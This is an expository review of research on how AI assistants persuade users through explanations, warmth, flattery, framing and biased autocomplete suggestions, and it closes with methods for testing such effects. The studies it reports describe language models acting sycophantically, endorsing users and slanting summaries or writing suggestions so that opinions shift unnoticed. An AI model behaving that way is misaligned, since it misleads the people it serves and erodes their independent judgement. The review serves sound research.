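A longer answer may contain more reasons or only appear to, and Chaiken's comparison of two arguments with six could not separate these possibilities. Petty and Cacioppo separated them in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984) by giving students three or nine arguments for a comprehensive exam, either all strong or all weak. Students with little at stake agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, and extra weak ones did not persuade them.

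In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People overestimated how accurate the answers were when they saw the model's default explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate. This doesn't show that people were responding to length alone, since a longer explanation might also contain more plausible reasons.

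A language model can explain a wrong answer as fully as a right one, so a good explanation alone isn't a sound reason to trust an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how such explanations affect users. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. The participants looked for explanations and sources, and they took contradictions as a sign of unreliability. In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it explained its answer and whether it gave clickable sources.

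Explanations made people rely more on Theta both when it was right and when it was wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Adding either one made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. When an explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on that answer less than they did with no explanation. At least some participants were therefore reading what the explanations said, not just responding to their length.

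Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive GPT-4o's explanations were meant to be while keeping their length roughly constant. The 320 participants used a table of facts to judge either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction. Others also saw its explanation, which the researchers had told it to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

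People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = .03). More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further, and reliance seemed to decline with the extreme version, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. Accuracy was about the same in every group. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because people given explanations followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right ones.

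Both of these experiments compared an explanation with no explanation, so they varied the reasons given as well as the length. The detailed answers that Wu and colleagues tested also added both. To isolate length, researchers would have to add sentences that give no further support. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) came close to this. Its assistant made the same arguments with or without analogies drawn from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The analogies added about 21 words and no new argument. When the assistant's tone was neutral, they made it about 7 points *less* persuasive on a 100-point scale. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant material may have diluted the arguments, and cite evidence that AI arguments persuade more when they are dense with information. But personal references do more than add length, so the study can't show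 how impersonal padding would affect persuasion.

### Warmth

People judge one another largely on warmth and competence, and a warm adviser seems to mean well. Chaiken found that a likable communicator swayed people who had little at stake, which suggests that a friendly assistant might do the same. Yazan and colleagues also tested this in their experiment and found the opposite.

Yazan and colleagues had 407 British participants read about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for the barrier's risks. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which used a fixed set of points to argue that the experts had exaggerated. The warm version of the assistant opened with praise such as "Great question" and used emojis. The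 researchers measured persuasion by how far confidence in the experts fell.

Among participants who saw no personal analogies, warmth reduced persuasion by about 7 points (p = .031). Among those who did, warmth increased persuasion by about 4 points, based on the model's coefficients. The warm assistant with analogies was roughly as persuasive as the neutral one without them. Warmth had no detectable effect on the decision itself. In every group, 54% to 60% of people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

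The evidence for the 7-point effect is not very strong. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.20 or more, and the estimate for warmth was 0.15, so the true effect may well be smaller. The effect was also no longer significant once the analysis included answer length and readability. The warm answers were easier to read than the neutral ones but less persuasive, which doesn't fit well with the idea that fluency always makes text more convincing, although warmth and readability changed together. Participants rated even the neutral assistants above the midpoint for warmth, so the study compared friendly assistants with very friendly ones.

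Other evidence also suggests that tone alone has small effects. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people trusted a pessimistic chatbot 0.22 points less than an optimistic one, and the model behind that estimate explained under 2% of the variation in trust. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment. In one part, 804 Americans imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement strongly affected how far they thought they were in the right. Style had no significant effect on that judgement or on their willingness to make amends, and it did not change the effect of endorsement. The experiment rules out a large effect of style, but it could easily have missed one smaller than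 about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. That was the margin of error for endorsement, and the margin for style should be similar.

Users seldom mention warmth unprompted. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's warmth affects whether people check its answers, only seven participants brought it up, and four of them saw it as a negative. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". The rest may not have noticed the warmth or may have thought it irrelevant, and researchers can't tell which from answers to an open question.

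Training an assistant to sound warmer may also change the content of its answers. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, research that the Oxford Internet Institute presented in April 2026, compared models before and after such training. When users stated a false belief along with their question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when users also expressed emotion, and 6.8 points on plain questions. A tester who makes answers warmer while keeping every claim the same can measure how tone affects readers, but will miss any errors that the training introduced.

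### Flattery and agreement

An assistant can flatter a user by praising them or agreeing with them, and researchers call both *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists quite different measures of it, such as whether an assistant accepts factual errors and whether it endorses what someone did in a personal conflict. Praise can be a peripheral cue in the strict sense, but endorsement is harder to classify because "you did the right thing" is a claim about the matter in dispute.

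People respond to a computer's praise even when they know it means nothing. In Fogg and Nass's *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer. Those who got praise they knew was unrelated to their work felt better, rated their own performance higher and thought more of the computer than those who got neutral feedback. Their responses resembled those of people who believed the praise was sincere. The experiment did not test whether praise made people believe what the computer told them.

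Most of the recent experiments are about agreement. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. Two used imagined dilemmas based on disputes from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns of live chat. The table shows how agreement from the AI, compared with disapproval, changed ratings on a seven-point scale.

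| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, "AI" or "human" label on the reply | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

These effects are large, though smallest in the most realistic setting. The comparison group talked to an AI that disapproved, so some of the gap could come from criticism making people doubt themselves. For this reason, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* uses a neutral AI as the main comparison. Cheng and colleagues had trouble with that approach because readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet agreement.

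The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or address their point of view. A reader who thought carefully about such a reply would have been reasoning from a one-sided account, so some of the effect may have occurred through the central route.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tried to separate the effects of facts from those of validation. In three experiments with 3,285 Americans, chatbots either affirmed or challenged participants' views on gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with the disagreeable ones did the reverse. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions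 that they are "better than average"* that the third experiment had 1,183 participants and split both kinds of chatbot into versions that supplied facts and versions that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

This suggests that the pleasant part of flattery has less effect on political beliefs than the selection of facts that comes with it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how selection can mislead even a perfectly rational user, without any praise. The user tries to work out a rule from examples the assistant supplies. If the assistant chooses examples that fit the user's hypothesis, instead of drawing them from what the true rule allows, each one seems to confirm the hypothesis, and the user becomes surer without getting closer to the truth. In the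 experiment, the rule was "even numbers". Only 5.9% of people who used an ordinary chatbot discovered it, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences that fitted the rule. The ordinary chatbot's behaviour was indistinguishable from that of one instructed to confirm the user's guess.

#### Whether users see flattery as bias

Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective. Stanford takes this to suggest that users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. One possible reason is that the models seldom said outright that the user was right. When one user asked whether they had been wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two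 years that they were unemployed, a model replied that this seemed "to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

These ratings are good evidence that people misjudge how balanced a flattering assistant is, but weaker evidence that they fail to notice that it agrees with them. Someone who thinks they are right will naturally see an assistant that agrees as fair, even if they notice the agreement. The ratings also don't show whether people realised that their views had hardened.

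Perceived objectivity does seem to affect how much agreement influences people. In the experiment with "AI" and "human" labels, agreement had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective. The label did not change that influence, although people trusted the supposed AI less. But the researchers did not control who saw the adviser as objective, and people who liked the advice may have rated the adviser as more objective for that reason.

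### Several cues at once in political writing

Ordinary AI prose combines most of these features. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied the combined effect when people use AI to write under their own names. Readers thought they were judging human authors and were told nothing about AI, so the results don't show how people respond to an assistant talking to them directly.

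In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions as a rating, a list of reasons and a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on one of these, and participants could edit it until it reflected their view. Participants made changes only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs and their authors.

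On 100-point scales, AI help made paragraphs seem 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer. Their writers seemed 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 more optimistic, 4.5 friendlier and 4.5 more extreme in their opinions. They also seemed better educated and richer. The changes were largest when the model worked from only a rating or a list of reasons, but they remained when it had the writer's full paragraph.

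Two follow-up studies with 8,798 further readers tested whether these impressions had consequences. In one, 802 people decided how much of 20p to entrust to a paragraph's author, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. In the other, 7,996 people rated their agreement with political propositions before and after reading a paragraph. The table shows the advantage of AI-assisted writing over human writing. "Distortion" is how much the AI version changed readers' impressions compared with the writer's own paragraph.

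| | Low distortion | Overall | High distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money entrusted to the author | 0.58p | 1.56p | 2.49p |
| Extra movement towards the author's position, in points out of 100 | no reliable difference (p = .88) | 1.41 | 2.87 |

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come specifically from AI that distorts. The pattern fits, but they did not assign distortion at random. AI help changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who had already seemed confident gained 2.6. The high-distortion comparison may therefore partly compare competent AI text with poor human text. Informativeness changed more than any other rating on these scales, so the AI versions probably contained better arguments as well as better prose.

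Another of their studies shows how hard it would be to remove one cue without affecting others. The researchers had a model write several candidate paragraphs and picked the one least likely to distort the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration of political stance by 54.6%, but it also reduced the gains in perceived confidence and clarity by about 27% each, because readers tended to see confident, clear writing as more extreme. An experiment that edits an assistant's answers for warmth or fluency can run into the same problem, so researchers would need ratings of the other cues to know what they had changed.

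## Framing, selective emphasis and suggested text

Two accurate answers to the same question can leave readers with different opinions. The answers may describe the same facts in different words (equivalence framing), or they may select different facts or give some more prominence (emphasis framing). An assistant can do either in its own answers or in the sentences it suggests while someone is writing. In the second case, the slanted text may go out under the user's name.

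### Equivalence framing

The standard example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1981 asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme, whose outcome was certain. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

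Even these descriptions aren't perfectly equivalent, because "save 200" leaves unstated what happens to the other 400. Someone who takes it to mean "at least 200" has a sensible reason to prefer that option.

*Attribute framing* is a simpler form, which describes a single feature in positive or negative terms. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* cites an experiment by Levin and colleagues in which people rated a medical treatment more effective when they read its success rate instead of its failure rate. An assistant makes this choice when it calls a test "95% accurate" rather than "wrong one time in twenty".

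Milder wording doesn't always change how people react. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, recruited 179 American Republicans to read ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. Each headline appeared either unchanged or after a language model had replaced the emotive words with milder ones. The milder wording didn't affect how trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed, or whether people would consider the view behind them. In a second experiment, the model reframed the issue itself, and conservatives' ratings improved on all three measures. Both experiments measured reactions to headlines, not changes in opinion on the issues.

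Feroz and Kunst also had six language models simulate the participants. In the first experiment, the simulated readers responded strongly to the milder words that real readers ignored. A team that tests an assistant's wording on simulated users could therefore find an effect that doesn't exist in people.

### Whether selection counts as a cue

Emphasis framing changes which facts a reader learns, not just how they are worded. Suppose someone asks an assistant about laser eye surgery. If it says that 95% of patients are satisfied, they can work out that 5% are not, and vice versa. But they can't work out from either figure that the surgery often causes dry eyes. Someone who is told about dry eyes has different evidence from someone who isn't, so the two can reasonably reach different conclusions.

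Selection misleads when the reader mistakes a one-sided set of facts for a fair sample. Readers can allow for missing disadvantages if they know that the assistant has listed only advantages. If they assume that it covered both sides, they will conclude that the disadvantages must be minor. People made a similar mistake when they tried to work out the number rule from a chatbot's examples.

The heat pump answer falls in between, because it mentioned both kinds of cost but gave one far more space. Researchers also draw the boundary in different places. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for AI news summaries, defines framing as meaning beyond the literal claims, so it covers choices of wording and structure that guide how people interpret the same facts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists a broader set of biases, including favouring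 some facts over others and leaving out background readers need to understand an event.

A tester has to decide whether omission counts as a cue before running an experiment. Matched responses make the same claims, so they can test wording, order and prominence but not omission. If the tester includes omission, the responses must differ in content, and any change in belief will partly reflect the evidence in the extra facts. If the tester excludes it, a null result doesn't rule out that the assistant influences people by leaving facts out. A team that decides afterwards could find that missing facts had an effect and wording did not, then report that effect as evidence about tone.

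### Summaries with a slant

Two large experiments tested summaries that favoured one side. The first, reported in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), used only factually accurate text. Its 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, which wrote three versions. For the default version, the researchers told it to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions to adopt. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

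Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve results: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written using only those results, but that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. The summary added no new facts, but it repeated and highlighted the facts on one side.

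The table gives the effects on opinions in standard deviations, so that the two experiments are comparable.

| Summary | Compared with | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| History, default | Wikipedia | 0.14 more liberal |
| History, liberal framing | Wikipedia | 0.28 more liberal |
| History, conservative framing | Wikipedia | 0.13 more conservative |
| Search results, benefits only | The same page without a summary | 0.25 more favourable |
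| Search results, harms only | The same page without a summary | 0.27 less favourable |

The default history summary is the closest to ordinary use, because nobody asked for a slant. It moved the average from 3.47 to 3.57 on the five-point scale, but this is the least secure of the results. The effect was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, and a Bayesian analysis moderately favoured no effect in each group. The liberal version affected all three groups, while the conservative version reliably affected only conservatives. The experiment shows that the default summary and Wikipedia left people with different opinions. It can't show which was slanted, because Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard, or whether the difference came from wording or from the choice of facts. Shu and colleagues also don't report whether readers noticed a slant.

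Xu and colleagues had better control over the facts, since the control group could read every point on the page. But they call their summaries "benefit-framed" and "harm-framed", which could suggest equivalence framing, even though the summaries gave different facts. Repetition may account for some of the effect, because people who were given a summary saw one side's points twice. Some pages also contained false health claims, which the researchers corrected afterwards, so the study didn't test only emphasis among true statements.

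The summaries of harms also shifted people's intentions and policy views, by 0.21 and 0.23 standard deviations, while the summaries of benefits had no reliable effect on either. Moving the summary of harms from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by another 0.17. The position of the summary of benefits made no reliable difference.

*First Impressions* (2026) describes more direct evidence that readers misjudge balance: Govers and colleagues found that AI summaries made polarised social media discussions look balanced. A summary can also reduce slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that three AI browsers' summaries were less ideologically biased than the original articles. However, in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and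 colleagues (2025) found that older models changed the sentiment of their source about 22% of the time.

### Writing with an opinionated model

Readers can see that a summary is in someone else's words, but this is less clear when an assistant finishes their own sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that such suggestions can change opinions on a public issue. They call the effect *latent persuasion* because a model that produces some views more often than others could cause it without anyone intending to persuade.

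The study's 1,506 American participants wrote at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post that asked whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, with a hidden instruction to explain why social media was good (508 people) or bad (491 people). When a participant stopped typing for three quarters of a second, the assistant requested a suggestion, which soon appeared in grey after the cursor. Participants could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing. The model's full sentences supported the intended side 86% of the time.

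Independent judges then labelled every sentence in the posts. People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Each assistant moved the average opinion in the posts by about half a standard deviation.

Convenience explains some of this effect. The effect was larger among participants who finished in under 160 seconds, as one would expect if they were accepting suggestions to finish quickly. But the posts of people who took four to six minutes still leaned towards the model's position by 0.34 standard deviations. Most participants also did much of the writing themselves. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

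The assistants changed people's stated opinions less than half as much as they changed the text people wrote. In a later survey, 35% of the control group said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the positive assistant, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted answers 0.19 standard deviations the other way. A tester who measured only the text would have greatly overestimated how far opinions had moved.

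#### What participants said about the slant

Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" and whether the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. The table separates participants whose own view matched the model's from those who disagreed with it.

| | Model shared the user's view | Model opposed the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
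| Said the assistant inspired or changed their argument | 34% | about 20% |

Even among people who disagreed with the model, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable. Most participants in both groups did not report any influence. This is fairly good evidence that people overlooked the slant, but it isn't conclusive, because each question asked about two things at once. Someone could find a suggestion reasonable and still see that it was one-sided. We also can't tell from the influence question which individuals were wrong, since the model may have had no effect on many who denied being influenced.

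The researchers asked participants about their prior opinions only after the task, since stating a view beforehand might have committed people to it. These recalled opinions differed between the groups by 14% of a standard deviation, even though random assignment should have made the groups' actual starting opinions nearly the same. Some people may have remembered their old view as closer to their new one than it was.

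### The experiments with warnings

In March 2026, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, extended the method to five more topics. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes the two experiments.

The first had 1,485 participants, who wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words as they wrote from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third read a fixed list of the model's arguments, then wrote without an assistant. Everyone then gave their opinion on testing in a survey that also covered unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

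On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The assistant also had a stronger effect than a list of arguments. About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions also leaned towards the assistant's position.

The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task, so it could track how each person's views changed. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested text saying that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants with the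 assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's opinions did not change.

Again, few people noticed the influence. According to Science News, roughly three quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Dolan reports that most also denied that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments. The second experiment had a record of earlier opinions, so researchers could compare these denials with a measured shift for the group as a whole, which was not possible in the 2023 experiment.

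The researchers expected people to resist the bias if they knew about it, so they warned some participants before the task that the assistant was biased and told others straight after it. Neither approach reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

If participants took in the warnings, the suggestions can't have worked mainly because people were unaware of the bias. A person can know that an assistant is slanted and still fail to correct for it, either because they don't know how far it has moved them or because each suggestion seems true on its own. But the 1,097 participants were split into at least four groups, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings. The result also may not apply to other kinds of AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention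 helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning helped people who then talked with a persuasive model.

### How suggestions redirect thought

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) repeated the social media task with 19 participants to find out what happens while people write. Straight after each session, they played it back to the writer, pausing when a suggestion appeared and asking what the writer had been thinking. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

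The interviews suggest a sequence of three steps. First, the writer's attention shifts to the suggestion, which appears during a pause, when the writer would otherwise be working out what to say next. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said. Another typed quickly to stop the suggestions from appearing.

The writer then usually decides whether to accept the suggestion by asking whether they agree with it. On a topic with true points on both sides, they can agree with suggestions that favor either one. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions, because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!" Fluent writing also seems to have signaled expertise to at least one writer, who thought the vocabulary was that of someone who had researched the topic and began accepting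 suggestions without reading them to the end.

Finally, the writer adapts the idea by rewording it or adding a personal example. Suggestions could also steer people who rejected them. Two participants disliked the assistant's suggestions and wrote counterarguments, but they were still writing about the topic the assistant had chosen.

Participants felt in control throughout because they could refuse or edit any suggestion. One denied being influenced because they had turned some suggestions down. Participants did control which suggestions they used, but not which ones the assistant offered, and they could not see the points it left out. A user can therefore check every sentence for truth and still produce a one-sided essay.

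Like the interviews, the logs suggest that people paid attention to what the assistant wrote. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds. The researchers estimated that the control group's pauses would have triggered only 72 seconds of suggestions, so people probably spent at least 37 seconds evaluating the suggestions.

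In the logs, people also tended to write about topics the assistant had suggested. The odds that a topic such as addiction or loneliness appeared in an essay were 3.97 times as high if the participant had seen at least one suggestion about it, and 1.65 times as high when counting only text that participants typed themselves. But the suggestions continued what people had already written, so someone who was going to write about loneliness anyway would have seen more suggestions about it, which could produce both figures without any influence from the assistant. The comparison between groups doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections. However, that comparison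 includes suggested text that people accepted, so the evidence that suggestions change what people write in their own words is weaker. Bhat and colleagues say that their work is "not strictly causal".

### Self-persuasion or exposure to arguments

There are two main explanations for why people's opinions changed. The simpler one is exposure, meaning that people read the arguments in the suggestions and some found them convincing, as they might have in a leaflet. On this account, a biased writing assistant is a case of emphasis framing, and the inline text box is just the delivery method.

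The other explanation is *self-persuasion*, in which expressing a view leads people to adopt it. Irving Janis and Bert King found in 1954 that students who gave a talk for an assigned position tended to change their minds more than students who listened to it. Williams-Ceci described three possible mechanisms to Dolan. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written because the mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their opinion from what they have written (self-perception). Or writing about one side may make that side's arguments come to mind more easily (biased scanning).

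The comparison with the list of arguments is evidence against exposure alone explaining the effect, since both groups saw arguments from the same model and the people who wrote with it changed their views more. But the two groups may not have had equal exposure, because people can skim a list. A suggestion appears by itself in the middle of a sentence, continues the writer's own thought, and is hard to ignore, as Bhat and colleagues' participants complained. The assistant may have had a larger effect because it made people read the arguments more closely.

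People who accepted no suggestions still shifted towards the model's position, which is hard to explain with the simplest version of self-persuasion because their essays contained none of the model's words. The effect on them may be larger than it looks. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accept none probably start further from its position than the control group does. They could still have persuaded themselves, because the suggestions may have influenced what they chose to write about. That explanation is plausible if their own sentences leaned towards the model's position, but exposure to the suggestions would be the better explanation if they argued against it and still shifted.

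Jakesch and colleagues offer another argument against exposure as the explanation. If the model had gradually convinced people, their posts should have moved further towards its side as they wrote, but the posts leaned that way from the first sentence. This is weak evidence, because a participant could accept a suggestion in the first sentence, and the judges would then count the model's words as the participant's opinion. Only the survey measured what participants believed, and they took it at the end. The paper also cites the model's strong influence on people who accepted many suggestions as evidence that writing had an effect, but people who already agreed with the model accepted more suggestions.

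Seeing the suggestions seems to be enough to produce some of the shift in opinion, and the act of writing may add to it. To separate the two effects, researchers could record the suggestions one person sees while writing and show them at the same moments to someone who only reads, or who is writing about an unrelated subject. If the reader's opinion moved as far as the first person's, self-persuasion would not be needed to explain the result.

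What developers should change depends on the answer. If people are responding to a one-sided set of arguments, a model that suggests points from both sides should remove most of the effect. If the act of writing also contributes, the timing of suggestions matters too. Bhat and colleagues propose showing suggestions inline only when the writer's direction is already clear, and putting any that could change the topic or stance in a sidebar. Naaman takes a similar precaution, using AI only after writing down some thoughts.

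## Separating the effect of the cue from the effect of the argument

To separate the effect of an assistant's tone from that of its reasons, a tester can change the tone while keeping the reasons fixed, vary both independently, or remove one feature of the assistant's behaviour and measure how persuasive it still is.

### Matched responses

*Matched responses* are versions of one answer that make the same claims and differ only in the cue being tested. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a confident tone affects what people believe about health supplements. The test has four steps.

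1. List the claims. The tester writes down everything the original answer asserts, including its conclusion, its figures and its advice. Software that extracts only factual claims would miss the advice, which can persuade people too.
2. Rewrite only the cue. Working from the list, the tester produces a plain version and a confident version, with the claims in the same order and about the same number of words. It's better to rewrite both than to compare the original with one rewrite, because any side effect of rewriting then affects both versions.
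3. Check the claims with blind raters. Raters who know neither the hypothesis nor which version is which mark the claims that each text makes and note any that the list lacks. A few pairs should contain a claim that the tester has changed on purpose, since raters who overlook those can't vouch for the rest. Raters should also score warmth, clarity and other cues, in case the rewriting changed more than confidence.
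4. Repeat the process for many topics, so that one odd text can't drive the result.

Confidence is hard to vary separately from the argument, because "zinc may shorten a cold" and "zinc shortens a cold" are different claims. One solution is to keep every "may" and "probably" that qualifies a fact and vary only phrases that add no information, such as "of course". The versions then differ less in tone, but any resulting difference in belief is easier to interpret.

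The need for many topics is partly statistical. If each person reads one answer, the standard error of the estimated tone effect is roughly

√(τ²/K + 2σ²/n)

where τ is how much the true effect varies between topics (as a standard deviation), K is the number of topics, σ is how much belief change varies between people, and n is the number of people who read each version. Suppose τ is 3 points, σ is 20 points and n is 1,000. With one topic the standard error is about 3.1 points, so a true average effect of 2 points would be lost in the noise. With 30 topics it is about 1.0. Recruiting more people shrinks only the second term, so a huge study of one text still says little about tone in general.

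Matching works best for single replies. In a conversation, people who read different first replies ask different questions, so the assistant's later claims no longer match.

### Crossing the cue with argument strength

A matched test measures the effect of tone only for the arguments the tester chose. Assistants give bad reasons as well as good ones, and a confident tone is more worrying if it mainly makes the bad ones more persuasive. To check for this, the tester makes a strong and a weak case for each conclusion and writes each case in both tones. The table shows invented results for the four versions, as average shifts in belief on a 100-point scale.

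| | Plain tone | Confident tone | Effect of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Weak arguments | 1 | 5 | 4 |

These results suggest that a confident tone makes up for a weak argument. Four of the five points that the confident, weak answer gains come from its tone, and the advantage of good arguments over bad ones falls from seven points to four when the tone is confident. But several other things could produce the same numbers.

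A confident tone may add fewer percentage points to strong arguments than to weak ones because strong arguments have already brought people close to 100%. Suppose everyone started out 90% sure of a claim. Strong arguments took them to 98% in a plain tone and 99% in a confident one, so the confident tone raised the odds from 49 to 99. Weak arguments took them to 91% and 95%, so it raised the odds from about 10 to 19. The confident tone roughly doubled the odds in both cases, so readers gave it about the same weight whatever the arguments were. If everyone had started at 50% and moved by the same number of percentage points, the confident tone would have multiplied the odds by 1.04 for strong arguments and 1.17 for weak ones, and the limit of the scale couldn't explain the difference. Testers should therefore choose claims that people are unsure about, or analyse the results as odds.

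The rewriting may also have changed the content. Hedges often show where an argument is weak, so an editor who changes "one small trial hinted" to "a trial found" has hidden a reason for doubt. Blind raters should catch this if the list of claims includes how good the evidence is.

Alternatively, readers may have weighed the arguments carefully but judged the weak ones too kindly because the wording was confident. To distinguish this from inattentive reading, the tester also has to vary how much people think, as Petty and colleagues did by changing the date of the exam. If the four-point effect disappears among people with a stake in the question, readers without one were probably using tone as a shortcut. If the effect remains, tone is more likely to be biasing how people judge the arguments.

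Finally, the pattern may be due to chance. It is a difference between two differences (4 − 1 = 3 points), which is harder to estimate than either one. With 500 people per version and the same spread of 20 points, its standard error is about 1.8, so a result of 3 would not be statistically significant. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,400 people per version, or 5,600 in all.

The tester also needs arguments that readers find weak, and readers may not find false arguments weak. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued for or against conspiracy theories. In the first study, participants rated the arguments for the theories at 4.11 out of 5 and those against at 3.84, although the chatbot made more false claims when it argued for them. It is safer to have a separate group of readers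 rate plainly worded versions of the arguments before the test.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

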